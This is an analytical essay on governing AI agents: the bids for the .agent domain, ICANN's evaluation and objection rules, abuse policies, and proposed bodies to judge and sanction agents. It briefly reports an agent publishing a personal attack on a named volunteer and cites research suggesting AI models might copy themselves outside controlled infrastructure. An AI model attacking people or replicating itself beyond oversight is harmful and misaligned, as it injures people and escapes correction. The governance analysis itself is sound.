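CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* identifies nine of the 13 applicants. OpenAI, Meta and Google all build AI models, and Google applied through its registry company, Charleston Road Registry. Another applicant lists Alibaba Cloud's website as its own. Radix, XYZ, Intercap and a subsidiary of Identity Digital belong to businesses that run many top-level domains. Identity Digital applied for 216 top-level domains in this round (Sugue, 2026, *Identity Digital bids for 216 new internet suffixes*). The ninth, Open Agent Registry, applied on behalf of a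 community of people who build and run agents.

A company that sells names under many domains has a reason to keep registration cheap and easy, while an AI company would be setting terms for its competitors' agents. ICANN's *Public Interest Commitments, Registry Voluntary Commitments, and Community Registration Policies* (2025), a draft chapter of its guidebook for applicants, bars registries from reserving a generic word for themselves and their affiliates. If OpenAI won, it therefore could not keep .agent for its own agents, though it could still decide what to charge other companies.

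### Twelve points out of sixteen

Open Agent Registry's community status gives it a chance to win without an auction. According to *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, a guide by Agent Community, the group behind the bid, the applicant can pay $50,000 to $80,000 for a Community Priority Evaluation, in which a panel from the consulting firm Analysys Mason scores the application. If Open Agent Registry is the only community applicant to score at least 12 out of 16, it wins. If several pass, they bid against each other.

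| Criterion | Points | Possible weakness of the .agent bid |
|---|---|---|
| How established the community is | 6 | It began only in January 2025 |
| How well the name fits the community | 4 | "Agent" also means estate agents, travel agents and spies |
| Who may register, and which names | 2 | The rules must restrict names to community members |
| Support from the community | 4 | Opposition from a relevant organisation could lower the score |

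The name could be the bid's biggest problem. If the panel found a strong match but recognised other common meanings, it would award two of the four points for the name, and the bid could lose only two more elsewhere and still pass. If the panel awarded no points for the name, the bid would need full marks on everything else. The applicant for .gay got none in 2012, partly because the word describes far more people than the community the applicant defined.

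Applicants also have to document two years of community activity. In *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, Nemethi (2026) dates the community's start to 3 January 2025, about nineteen months before the filing, so the bid could lose a point, depending on how the panel counts. Nemethi, who founded the non-profit behind the bid, reports nearly 30,000 members and signed endorsements from organisations including Hugging Face, Replit and Brave. The membership figure is weak evidence of commitment, because joining is free and takes less than a minute. The endorsements are better evidence, although one applicant for .music got no points for community establishment in 2012 because its 42 supporting organisations had never acted together.

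In *A critical and timely question*, written before the deadline, Dyson listed Alibaba Cloud among the bid's supporters. An entity linked to that company is now a rival, so early support did not necessarily mean a company would leave the domain to the community.

Community applicants face easier rules than in 2012, when the pass mark was 14 and only five passed. Kathy Kleiman, a co-founder of ICANN's noncommercial users' group, objected in 2025 that the panel would measure majority support within the community as the applicant defined it. She warned that a club for owners of Cherokee cars might outscore the Cherokee Nation. Open Agent Registry could similarly define its community as people who work with AI agents and leave out millions of estate agents.

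If no community applicant passes, ICANN holds an auction. The price rises until one bidder is left, and the winner pays the price at which the last rival dropped out, even if it was willing to pay more. In the last application round, .app sold for $25 million and .shop for $41.5 million. Dyson says the community bid lacks the money to win an ordinary auction.

Applicants can no longer settle such contests privately. In the last round, private auctions decided 218 of 234 contests, by the Agent Community's count, and the losers shared the winner's payment. Some companies applied for names mainly to collect that money. The ban on private settlements makes this harder, but an auction still favours the company that expects to earn the most from the domain, which may not be the one with the best plan for checking registrants.

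### Who can object

The community evaluation cannot start until ICANN has dealt with objections. The period for filing formal objections opened on 17 November 2026 and closes on 16 March 2027. Anyone can also comment on an application, and governments can issue early warnings, according to Domain Brief's *Weniger als die Hälfte der Bewerbungen steht noch in Konkurrenz*.

An objector must use one of four grounds:

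- **String confusion:** the proposed domain is too similar to an existing one or to another proposal.
- **Legal rights:** it infringes a trademark or similar right.
- **Limited public interest:** anyone may object on this ground.
- **Community:** an established institution objects for a clearly defined community.

WIPO handles the first two (Guillon, 2026, *New gTLDs*), and the International Chamber of Commerce handles the others. ICANN has also appointed three people who can object on public-interest and community grounds (CircleID, *ICANN Names Three Independent Objectors to Review 2026 New gTLD Applications*). A successful objection normally ends the application, but if the ground is string confusion, the two names compete with each other instead. An association of estate agents could therefore try to stop some or all of the .agent applications, but it would have to pay the panel's costs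 if it lost.

Applicants can still add or revise commitments in their applications in response to an objection, according to ICANN's *Glossary*. Critics can now press every applicant, including OpenAI and Google, for rules on identity checks or appeals.

### What the community bid would add

Open Agent Registry, Inc. would operate the domain, while a separate non-profit, the Agent Community Foundation, would direct its policy. Nemethi says the bid proposes writing its registration rules and governance promises into the registry's contract with ICANN. If ICANN agreed, the registry could not quietly drop these commitments, and they would still apply under a new operator.

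ICANN requires some things of any registry, so the bid's value lies in what it would add.

| Subject | Minimum for any winner | Community bid |
|---|---|---|
| Who may register | The registry decides, but cannot keep a generic word for itself | An identified person or organisation that accepts accountability for the agents under the name |
| Who makes the registry's own policy | The registry | The Agent Community Foundation |
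| Checking who is accountable | No special check for agents | Anyone dealing with an agent can check from its name that somebody has accepted accountability |
| Contesting an abuse suspension | No required appeal | A challenge procedure run by the registry |

OpenAI, XYZ or another rival could offer more than the minimum. ICANN may also impose extra safeguards if it decides that .agent belongs to a sensitive category, such as names that consumers tend to trust. Whichever company won, registrants would then have to promise to obey privacy, consumer protection and other laws.

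The Agent Community compares .agent with .edu, which is for accredited institutions, and .bank, which admits only verified, regulated banks. Both comparisons overstate how well a registry could vet applicants for .agent. A regulator or accreditor has already inspected a bank or college before it applies for a name, so the registry can check a licence or accreditation. Operators of AI agents generally have no such credentials. A registry could verify who they were but would learn little from that about how their agents behaved.

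The separate foundation is meant to stop the registry from bending the rules in its own favour. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* acknowledges that the applicant is itself a company and argues that what matters is whether anyone can take control away from it. Members who verify themselves would have a say in governance, and a two-person project would have the same standing as a large laboratory. This would make it harder for a company to buy influence, but it might also leave the rules to people who build agents, with little say for people those agents harm.

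### Can ICANN enforce accountability?

According to ICANN's draft guidebook, ICANN will approve a voluntary commitment only if ICANN and the applicant agree that it would be enforceable under ICANN's bylaws and in practice. ICANN applies the same evaluation criteria to community registration rules.

The identity requirement has a good chance of passing, because the board's 2024 decision ruled out content restrictions but left room for rules on who may hold a name. ICANN could ask the registry for records showing that it had checked each registrant, and could confirm that registrants had agreed to be accountable for their agents. But ICANN could not make a registrant compensate somebody their agent had harmed, so the victim would still need a settlement or a court judgment.

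Victims would be better off if they could find out whom to sue. Nemethi writes that accountability can be public "while identity stays private", with the identity revealed only when necessary. That would ease the privacy problem with identity checks, but Nemethi's account leaves out who would decide when to reveal a name, what evidence they would need and how long it would take. These details would determine whether someone like Scott Shambaugh waited days or years for an answer.

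The promise to follow the foundation's policy also has limits. ICANN could check whether the registry had adopted one of the foundation's decisions about eligibility. But if the foundation banned agents from publishing personal attacks, asking ICANN to enforce the ban would raise the same problem as asking it to enforce any other content rule. The registry would probably have to enforce the ban under its own terms.

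### If MJ Rathbun had used a .agent name

Open Agent Registry's *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026) covers ICANN's five kinds of DNS abuse, plus leftover address records that someone is using maliciously. If MJ Rathbun had published its attack on Shambaugh from a .agent website, Shambaugh could have emailed the registry and received an acknowledgement within two business days. A reviewer would have found that the post fell outside these categories. The registry refuses to "assess or adjudicate" registrants' services or speech, so it would have referred Shambaugh to the web host, the site's operator or the authorities.

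Other harmful agents would get similarly uneven treatment.

| What the agent does | Likely result under the abuse policy |
|---|---|
| Sends people to a fake bank login page | The registry can suspend the name for phishing |
| Controls a network of infected computers | The registry can suspend the name as part of a botnet |
| Takes $40 for data and never delivers it | Usually none, because fraud alone is not on the list |
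| Sends a volunteer 500 unwanted messages | None, unless the messages deliver a listed threat |
| Fixes prices with other agents | None |

A registrar might still act on the $40 fraud, because ICANN requires registrars to forbid fraud in their contracts with customers. The registry's policy does not commit the registry to act on it. A registrant who lied about their identity could presumably lose the name for breaking the registration rules, even if their agent had done no harm.

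The policy is better for registrants than ICANN's minimum because the registry promises to tell them what it did and why, and to let them challenge the decision. But the policy sets no deadline for a decision and does not specify who would hear the challenge. Open Agent Registry can also change the policy by publishing a new version, so the right to challenge a suspension would be secure only if the registry's contract with ICANN also guaranteed it.

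A suspension could also repeat the mooo.com mistake. The Agent Community gives fleet.logistics.agent as a possible address for 200 delivery drones. If the registry suspended logistics.agent because of phishing at another address under that name, the drones could no longer be reached through theirs. The registry says it will choose a proportionate measure.

A registry can reasonably stay out of arguments about speech, since it may have few people qualified to settle them. But Agent Community's bid also presents .agent as a sign of trust, alongside .edu and .gov. Agent Community says elsewhere that a domain name does not by itself make an agent safe. Customers may not know that, and could trust a dishonest agent more because it has a .agent name.

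### Dyson's case for compulsory insurance

Dyson wants a stronger check on registrants. She discloses that she is an unpaid advocate and named adviser for the bid. She thinks companies that profit from agents should not certify them. ICANN offers useful infrastructure, and a registry could add its own requirements, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose information and undergo outside audits.

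Dyson's most concrete proposal is to require liability insurance for anyone registering an agent under .agent. She would trust an insurer's judgment over a marketing firm's because the insurer would have its own money at risk. She accepts that insurance would make registration more expensive and calls this "good friction".

Insurance could deal with some of the conduct that the abuse policy leaves out. Suppose one agent in 500 causes $50,000 of insured damage each year. An insurer would have to charge an average of $100 per agent to cover the claims, before its own expenses. If agents that handled payments caused the same damage ten times as often, their operators would pay $1,000 per agent. The higher price would discourage risky uses without requiring the registry to judge anyone's speech. Insurance would also compensate some victims, which a suspension would not.

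But insurers would have little claims history for setting prices. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate harm, so an insurer might refuse to pay if an operator had ordered an agent to defame someone. If every insurer turned an operator down, the operator would lose access to .agent and have no registry decision to appeal.

Dyson proposes insurance, which Nemethi's summary of the filed commitments does not mention. An insurance requirement might fit ICANN's limits better than a promise of good behaviour, because a registry can check whether someone has an insurance certificate. The registry would still have to decide how much cover to require and what to do when a policy lapsed.

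### Operators can choose another domain

Every additional requirement gives operators a reason to use .com, .ai or no domain name at all. Some of the operators who avoided .agent would be dishonest, but others would be hobbyists who could not afford insurance or people who did not want to put their identity on file. Dyson expects .agent to serve mainly agents sold to individuals and small businesses, because larger customers will have their own contracts and security checks.

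This makes Nemethi's warning, which Dyson quotes, seem exaggerated. He told her that a commercial winner would probably control the naming layer for "every AI agent on the internet". The Agent Community's own specification for finding agents already works with ordinary domains, and the group says that trust does not depend on .agent existing. An operator who disliked OpenAI's terms for .agent could register elsewhere. The winner would have much more power if websites or customers started refusing agents without a .agent name. Exclusion from the domain would then also be far more serious.

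The community bid's answer is to let holders of any domain name meet the same verification standard, possibly with other organisations doing the checks. This would help honest operators who already had a .com name, and the standard could survive if the bid lost. It would also weaken the penalty of losing a .agent name, because a banned operator might be verified again under another domain unless the organisations shared information.

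## Could a multistakeholder body judge and sanction agents?

The community bid for .agent would check who is behind each name but leave most complaints about behaviour to others. Several researchers have proposed institutions that could hear such complaints. They disagree about who should judge an agent and where the power to punish it would come from.

### What researchers have proposed

The proposals closest to ICANN are mainly about names, and deciding who is entitled to a name is much easier than deciding whether an agent defrauded somebody. Huang and colleagues, whose Agent Name Service would rely on an authority like ICANN, call policies on dispute resolution crucial but do not write any. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) cites ICANN as a precedent for an index of agents at MIT run by a consortium. *AICID* (2026) proposes a non-profit that would give identifiers to AI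 systems that contribute to scientific research. The non-profit would arbitrate disputes over the misuse of an identifier, and its board would include publishers, universities, AI developers and others.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the state a larger role. A register would identify the person or company answerable for each agent. A government would run the register or accredit an independent operator, which would owe a court or regulator duties of independence, accurate record-keeping and confidentiality. Businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly proposes a public registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its credentials and trace its owner.

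Ruan has designed a much fuller set of institutions. *Governance by Design* describes sixteen, including one that enforces membership rules and another that hears appeals and builds up precedents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) divides power over each task between a branch that sets the rules, one that does the work and one that judges the result. Contested cases go to a "Judicial DAO". Members of a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, typically govern it by voting through software on a blockchain. There is little evidence yet that these courts would work, because the paper's case study is a design exercise. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token are part of the design.

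*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) argues that central regulators are vulnerable to capture. It proposes instead using financial incentives to recruit jurors from a wide pool, and letting software carry out their verdict automatically. The software could pay compensation, impose a fine or change which data the agent may use.

### Who would hold the seats?

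*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares two organisations that already set technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is responsible for most of the internet's protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies in December 2025, looks after shared software for agents, including the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

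| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | Mostly a committee of ten contributors, drawn at random | Eight "platinum" members appoint one director each, and "gold" members share one more |
| Who can remove them | Twenty eligible participants can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters vote of another randomly drawn committee | The wider community has no way to remove them |
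| Who can block changes | Working groups decide by "rough consensus" | Anthropic, Block or OpenAI can veto changes to the charter for the first three years |

The charter allows only eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation writes standards and does not punish agents. If a similar board did punish them, Amazon and Cloudflare would both have seats, but Perplexity and Meta would not have one of the eight. Amazon and Cloudflare have each accused Perplexity of breaking their rules, and Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant.

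Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that any member has abused its position, and they accept that a small group may be able to fix security problems faster. That is a reasonable argument for letting a few companies choose a message format, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether to shut out a competitor.

The IETF's system is fairer but does not stop companies from paying staff to take part. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019. People can qualify for the random draw by attending three of the last five meetings. Someone like Scott Shambaugh, who came across a harmful agent once, would be unlikely to do that. A body that judged agents could combine random selection with reserved seats for people who deal with agents but do not sell them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports cloud software, has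 a separate advisory board for organisations that use its software without selling it.

### Which offences, and whose complaints?

Agent registries could sign contracts with a non-profit body, much as domain registries do with ICANN. Model providers, payment companies and websites could also agree to act on its decisions. The most important rule would define what the body could punish.

CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* asks how such a body could avoid mission creep, since technical bodies tend to get drawn into disputes about content. The best protection would be a short, closed list of offences in its founding documents, such as fraud, impersonation, spreading malware, breaking into computers and lying to the registry. Chaffer and colleagues would also have their system track an agent's "societal impact", which a government or a hostile majority could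 stretch to cover almost anything.

ICANN's bylaws helped its board refuse new content commitments in 2024, but they had not kept such commitments out of the 2012 contracts. The list for agents should therefore limit the body's contracts as well as its policies, and operators should be able to enforce that limit in court.

Anyone an agent directly harms should be able to complain, even without a contract with anyone in the system. Domain contracts give people outside them no rights. But competitors or campaigners could use agents to file thousands of complaints. The system could require complainants to contact the nearest company first, as ICANN requires of people who report domain names, as long as that company had a short deadline to respond.

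Regular complainants, such as banks, could have a faster way to file complaints, but they should not get the presumption of credibility that Donuts gave the film studios.

### Evidence and emergency holds

The body could require specific evidence of continuing harm to place a short hold on an agent, and clear and convincing evidence to revoke its registration. If an accusation were enough for revocation, companies could use complaints to get rid of rivals, but if the body needed near-certainty before doing anything, a fraud could be finished before it acted. ICANN's Uniform Rapid Suspension system requires the stronger proof, and this has rarely stopped trademark owners from winning, though they may have used the system only for their easiest cases.

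Better records would help panels decide. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates facts that can be verified technically from judgements about whether an agent caused harm, which people could challenge. Some hardware can help prove which model ran and how much computing power it used. Chaffer and colleagues would record an agent's inputs and outputs permanently on a blockchain, but they are too optimistic in expecting this to remove disputes about the facts. Instructions sent with a stolen key can look just like the owner's, so even a perfect record of what the agent did could fail to show who instructed it.

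Emergency holds carry the greatest risk of censorship, because a hold can do as much damage as a penalty before anyone has proved wrongdoing. A hold could expire after 72 hours unless an outside panelist extended it, and no hold could last more than 14 days. The seizure of Dajaz1, which outlasted the government's last extension, shows why the expiry should be automatic. With automatic expiry, a slow panel would sometimes release a real fraudster. The body should accept that risk because it, not the operator, controls how quickly its panels work.

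### Hearings, penalties and appeals

The operator should see the evidence and have at least five days to answer before the panel decides. Assigning three panelists at random would remove complainants' incentive to choose whichever organisation favours them, as trademark owners can under the UDRP. Panels could decide most cases from invoices and logs, but would need a video hearing when the result depended on whether to believe the operator.

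Crowdsourced jurors would spread power more widely than a small professional panel, but an organised group could infiltrate them more easily, and automatic enforcement could take an operator's money before anyone heard an appeal. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that independent arbitrators will remain necessary, partly because people need an emotionally satisfying resolution, though it adds that the arbitrator may one day be an AI agent. An AI could usefully sort through the logs now, but a business that could lose its registration will probably want a person to decide.

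Ruan suggests graduated sanctions: warnings, slower service, suspension, removal and loss of a deposit. A published scale would make it harder for a panel to go easy on a large company or ruin a small one for the same offence. A panel could also lower an agent's spending limit or revoke a single version, which are much more targeted penalties than suspending a domain name. When Google penalised Entrust, it spared innocent customers by letting existing certificates run until they expired.

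Appeals should go to different panelists and cost the operator little. ICANN's outside arbitrators find for claimants far more often than its board does, but their process is too slow and expensive to copy. Most operators of agents would need something closer to a small claims court, with a decision within about a month. Operators should still be able to go to an ordinary court afterwards.

### Paying for it

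A body that depends on the companies it judges may hesitate to punish them. *AICID* proposes charging publishers, universities and other institutions an annual membership fee while keeping access to the register free. Such a fee suits a register of scientists better than a court, because a member angry about a ruling could threaten to leave. Nominet has already cut its voluntary payments to ICANN. Charging for each case would instead give panels a reason to attract complainants.

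A compulsory flat fee on every registration would avoid both problems. Suppose a registry system had 100,000 agents and 1% of them led to a case each year. At $4,000 a case, which is WIPO's price for three panelists in a small trademark dispute, the hearings would cost $4 million a year, or $40 per agent. A few large registries would collect most of this money and could still threaten to withhold it, so the body would need reserves.

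The body would also need money before it had any registrations. Ruan calls this a bootstrapping problem because setting up governance takes resources that only a working governance system could raise. Whoever paid for the first few years would have a great deal of influence over the rules.

### What people should vote on

Participants could vote on the body's rules and budget, but not on individual cases. Chaffer and colleagues propose giving experts more weight in their own fields, but someone would still have to decide who counts as an expert.

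Chandra and colleagues go further and would let the people an agent affects vote regularly on whether it keeps running. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and the result determines whether the agent receives computing power. The formula for the strength of each side is:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Here each *c* is one person's contribution. In their example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters' strength is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 6² = 36, so the supporters win even though they contributed less in total. The formula favors many backers over one rich one.

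It also rewards fake voters. If the opponent spread the same 36 across nine invented people, their strength would rise to (9 × 2)² = 324 and they would win easily. Chandra and colleagues assume a separate system has confirmed that each voter is a different human. They describe their central open problem as the danger that the agent could manipulate the people voting on it.

Voting alone would not help people with no organised group behind them, and ICANN represents such people poorly too. People harmed by agents would probably never meet, and few would stay involved for long after their case ended.

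### Four hundred false invoices

In a hypothetical case, a small bookkeeping firm has a registered agent that sends invoices for its clients. At 9:00 one Monday, the agent sends 400 firms false invoices for $480 each, a total of $192,000. By 9:30, six firms have paid and twenty have complained. The bookkeeper says that somebody hijacked the agent.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
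| First hour | Payment company | Freezes the account that received the money |
| First hour | Agent registry | Confirms that the agent is registered and puts its credential on hold |
| First hour | Model provider | Blocks the access key the agent was using and preserves the logs |
| First hour | The body's duty officer | Opens one case and tells all three companies when the hold expires |
| By hour 72 | One outside panelist | Lifts the hold or extends it to day 14 at the latest |
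| By day 8 | The bookkeeper | Has seen the evidence and replies |
| By day 14 | Three panelists | Decide what happened and what to revoke |

The false invoices justify stopping the agent in the first hour, before anyone decides whether the bookkeeper is guilty. The hold covers only this agent, so the bookkeeper's website, email and other agents keep working. The registry must use a reversible hold rather than revocation, which is permanent under the current Agent Name Service draft.

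Suppose the logs show that the false instructions came on Sunday night from an unfamiliar computer, using a stolen key, and the payment company finds no link between the bookkeeper and the account that received the money. Neither fact would settle the question alone, since a dishonest operator could borrow a computer or use a friend's account. But together with a police report about the theft, they might convince the panel.

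The panel then permanently revokes the stolen key and the certificate for the compromised version. The bookkeeper keeps the registration, the deposit and the agent's name, and gets a new certificate after fixing the security problem. The registry publicly records that the panel cleared the operator. Within 24 hours, each company that acted on the shared notice must lift its restriction or give the bookkeeper a separate reason for keeping it, so that an innocent operator doesn't have to win the same argument several times. The six firms that paid get their $2,880 back from the frozen account if the thief has not already moved it.

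The bookkeeper has still lost up to 14 days of business, or $4,200 at $300 a day. The body should reimburse some of the loss out of its registration fees. This would also give it a financial reason to release innocent operators sooner.

If the instructions had come from the bookkeeper's computer and the money had gone to the bookkeeper's own account, the panel could revoke all of the bookkeeper's registrations, give the deposit to the victims and send the file to the police. If the evidence remained evenly balanced, the panel could not revoke the registration, but it could require a person to approve each invoice for the next 60 days.

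### An agent with hated opinions

Now suppose the registered agent publishes essays praising a deposed dictator. The essays are lawful where the operator lives, and the agent labels itself accurately. Three thousand people complain, and a foreign government writes that the agent is causing social harm.

The body must decline the case on the first day. Lawful political speech is not on its list of offences, so the body should not impose a hold, appoint a panel or attach a warning to the agent's record. It also should not give the operator's name to the government. Blycha and colleagues would keep names out of the public register, which would help protect the operator from angry readers. A government with legal power over the registry could still demand the name, so the body should insist on a court order and tell the operator about the demand unless the court forbids it.

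If the body declined to act, no one would be forced to publish the essays. A website could still ban the agent under its own terms, and a court could order companies in its country to block the essays if they were illegal there. But a single complaint to one body would not remove the agent everywhere.

People would probably press the body to interpret the offenses on the list broadly. Somebody might claim that the essays are fraud because they contain historical errors. The definition of fraud should require a lie meant to obtain money or property, which would rule that complaint out. If the agent posted the essays under the names of 500 real people without their consent, the body could act against the impersonation, and it would have to do the same if the posts praised a popular charity.

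A vote would give this operator little protection. If 100 supporters and 1,000 opponents each contributed one unit under the formula above, the supporters would have a strength of 10,000 and the opponents 1,000,000. Chandra and colleagues limit their system to agents with a definable group of affected people, and a political essay on the open internet has no such group. Their limit is sensible, but somebody would have to enforce it when a large majority wanted the agent removed.

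### The case against having such a body

The most basic objection, which Mark Datysgeld makes in a comment on the article at CircleID, is that agents have no equivalent of the domain name system's root. Domain names work everywhere only if everyone uses the same root, but anyone can copy a downloaded model, retrain it and run it independently. Datysgeld says, without giving figures, that the bots plaguing the internet in 2026 run on local copies of Qwen and DeepSeek, two families of Chinese models. A body with power over registries would then mainly discipline people who had chosen to register, and they are probably more honest than average.

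Supporters can answer that registration could bring benefits operators want. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which registration brings some legal protection, and the highest tier also requires a bond and a procedure for disputes. Chandra and colleagues would cap the liability of companies that stay within approved limits. Such benefits could plausibly persuade operators to sign, but providing them generally requires legislation, which ICANN's contracts did not need.

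Websites and businesses could also refuse unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system reduces more harm as a larger share of agents register. So it would be weakest at the beginning. They also cite October 2026 research by Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy made outside the registry would have no credential to revoke, but companies that required a credential could still turn it away.

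The more effective these refusals became, the more the body might resemble a cartel. If the largest AI companies wrote the entry rules, they could require audits too expensive for a new competitor. Every member could then refuse the competitor's agents and blame the body. Banning fees and tests that aren't needed to prevent the listed offences would help, but competition authorities would need the power to inspect the rules.

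Governments could use the same system. Today, a state that wants an agent removed has to approach several companies, some of them abroad. With a single body, it could apply pressure in one place. Review panels have already faulted ICANN's board for deferring to governments over domain names, where much less was at stake than control of working agents. Publishing every government request would discourage some abuse, except where the law required secrecy.

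Critics can also argue that courts are enough. Blycha and colleagues point to a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. These cases show that victims and governments can use existing law against companies they can identify. Courts are much less useful to someone who loses $40 to an anonymous operator, or to a bookkeeper who needs a decision before the business fails.

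The strongest reply to all these objections is that companies already punish agents, usually without an independent appeal, and would keep that power if no new body were created. This is a good argument for having someone review the companies' decisions, but a weaker one for also letting the reviewer ban agents.

### One body or divided jobs?

A single body would be easier for victims to find and could keep its decisions consistent, but it would also concentrate mistakes and political pressure. The alternative is to leave each power with whoever can use it best and connect the holders through shared procedures.

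| Job | One body | Divided jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Its board and members | Legislatures, and each company for its own service |
| Stopping urgent harm | An order that binds everyone | Registries, providers and payment companies, for a limited time |
| Deciding disputed facts | The body's own panel | An independent panel, assigned at random |
| Imposing lasting penalties | The body | The companies that impose restrictions, or a court |
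| Hearing appeals | Another part of the same body | A different panel, then a court |
| If one part is captured | It could exclude an agent everywhere | The damage is usually limited to one service or type of case |

*AI Trust & Governance With DNS* (Williams, 2026) supports part of this division. Williams thinks that services for finding agents should stay neutral and leave policy to a separate layer. He works for Infoblox, a network security company that sells domain name services, and his slides overstate what the existing system offers by calling the UDRP, which covers only trademark disputes, a "universal domain takedown process". But the principle is sound, because a registry that only confirms who registered an agent has less reason to take sides over what the agent says.

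Different fields may also need different registries. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes registries that companies run for their own agents, registries shared across an industry such as healthcare, and public registries that anyone can join. A panel that understands hospital software may know little about false invoices. A single body could appoint specialists, but it would have trouble writing one set of penalties for all these settings.

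A serious weakness of division is that companies can ignore an outside panel, as some platforms do under the EU's dispute system, so the bookkeeper could win the case and still be blocked. Someone also has to notice when several companies each see a small part of the same fraud.

It is therefore better to divide the jobs but add a small shared office. The office would open cases, send notices, assign panelists and check that holds expired on time, but it could not switch off an agent. Companies would agree by contract that if a panel cleared an operator, they would lift any restrictions they had imposed because of the office's notices. They would not have to punish an agent when a panel found against it, so a captured panel could more easily free a guilty operator than silence an innocent one.

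This arrangement would do little against an anonymous operator with a downloaded model, and a determined fraudster could sometimes exploit the gaps between companies. A single body would also do little against the anonymous operator unless most online services agreed to require its credential. If they did, losing the credential could end an operator's business, so the appeal panel would need legal power to overrule the registry.
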